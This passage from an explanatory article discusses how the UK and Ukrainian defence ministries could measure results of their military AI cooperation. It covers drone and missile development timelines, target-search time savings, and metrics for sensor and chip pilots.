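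Streeting gave faster examples in his October speech. Companies designed, developed and delivered RAVEN, a ground-launched missile system, in four months from a two-sentence government requirement. The first eight systems cost less than $25 million. Small British companies also took attack drones from paper to first flight in three months and had them at the Ukrainian front within a year. Ministers pick their best cases for speeches, so these examples may not be typical. The government also told RAVEN's makers what it wanted, while companies in the September competition have to propose their own uses for the data.

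### What would count as a result

RAID has said publicly that it measures success by "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated", a standard that neither a competition nor an impressive test flight would meet.

A British-trained model in regular use by a Ukrainian unit would show that the declaration had led to results. The two ministries could publish the product's name, the date the unit began using it, and whether the unit kept using it after the trial. By late September, the Ukrainian companies on Avengers Labs had about one product in combat for every ten companies. At the same success rate, 12 British companies would produce roughly one. The British companies will probably need longer, because they are far from the front and have fewer contacts with the units that would fly their drones.

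For software that helps analysts, the ministries could report how much time it saves. YAC News relayed a Ukrainian claim that AI tools built on the dataset cut the time analysts spend searching for targets by up to 90%, which is a best-case figure. It would be more informative to have analysts search the same kind of video with and without a British model, then report the average time saved and the number of targets missed each way.

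The pilots need different measures. The cable's are the number of false alarms per night and the share of staged break-ins it detects. The defence ministry would be right to keep those figures secret for a working base, but it could run the same test on a disused airfield and publish the results. Engineers could test the chip by running the same detector on the prototype and on the best chip already on sale, then comparing power use, frames processed per second and price.

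Ukraine also needs to benefit from the exchange. The clearest sign that it has would be a British-trained model that its forces may use for free, or a British university solving a problem that a Ukrainian unit brought to it.

The August declaration has no review clause, so results don't have to be published by a particular date. The public may learn about them only when ministers choose to announce them or when members of either parliament ask.
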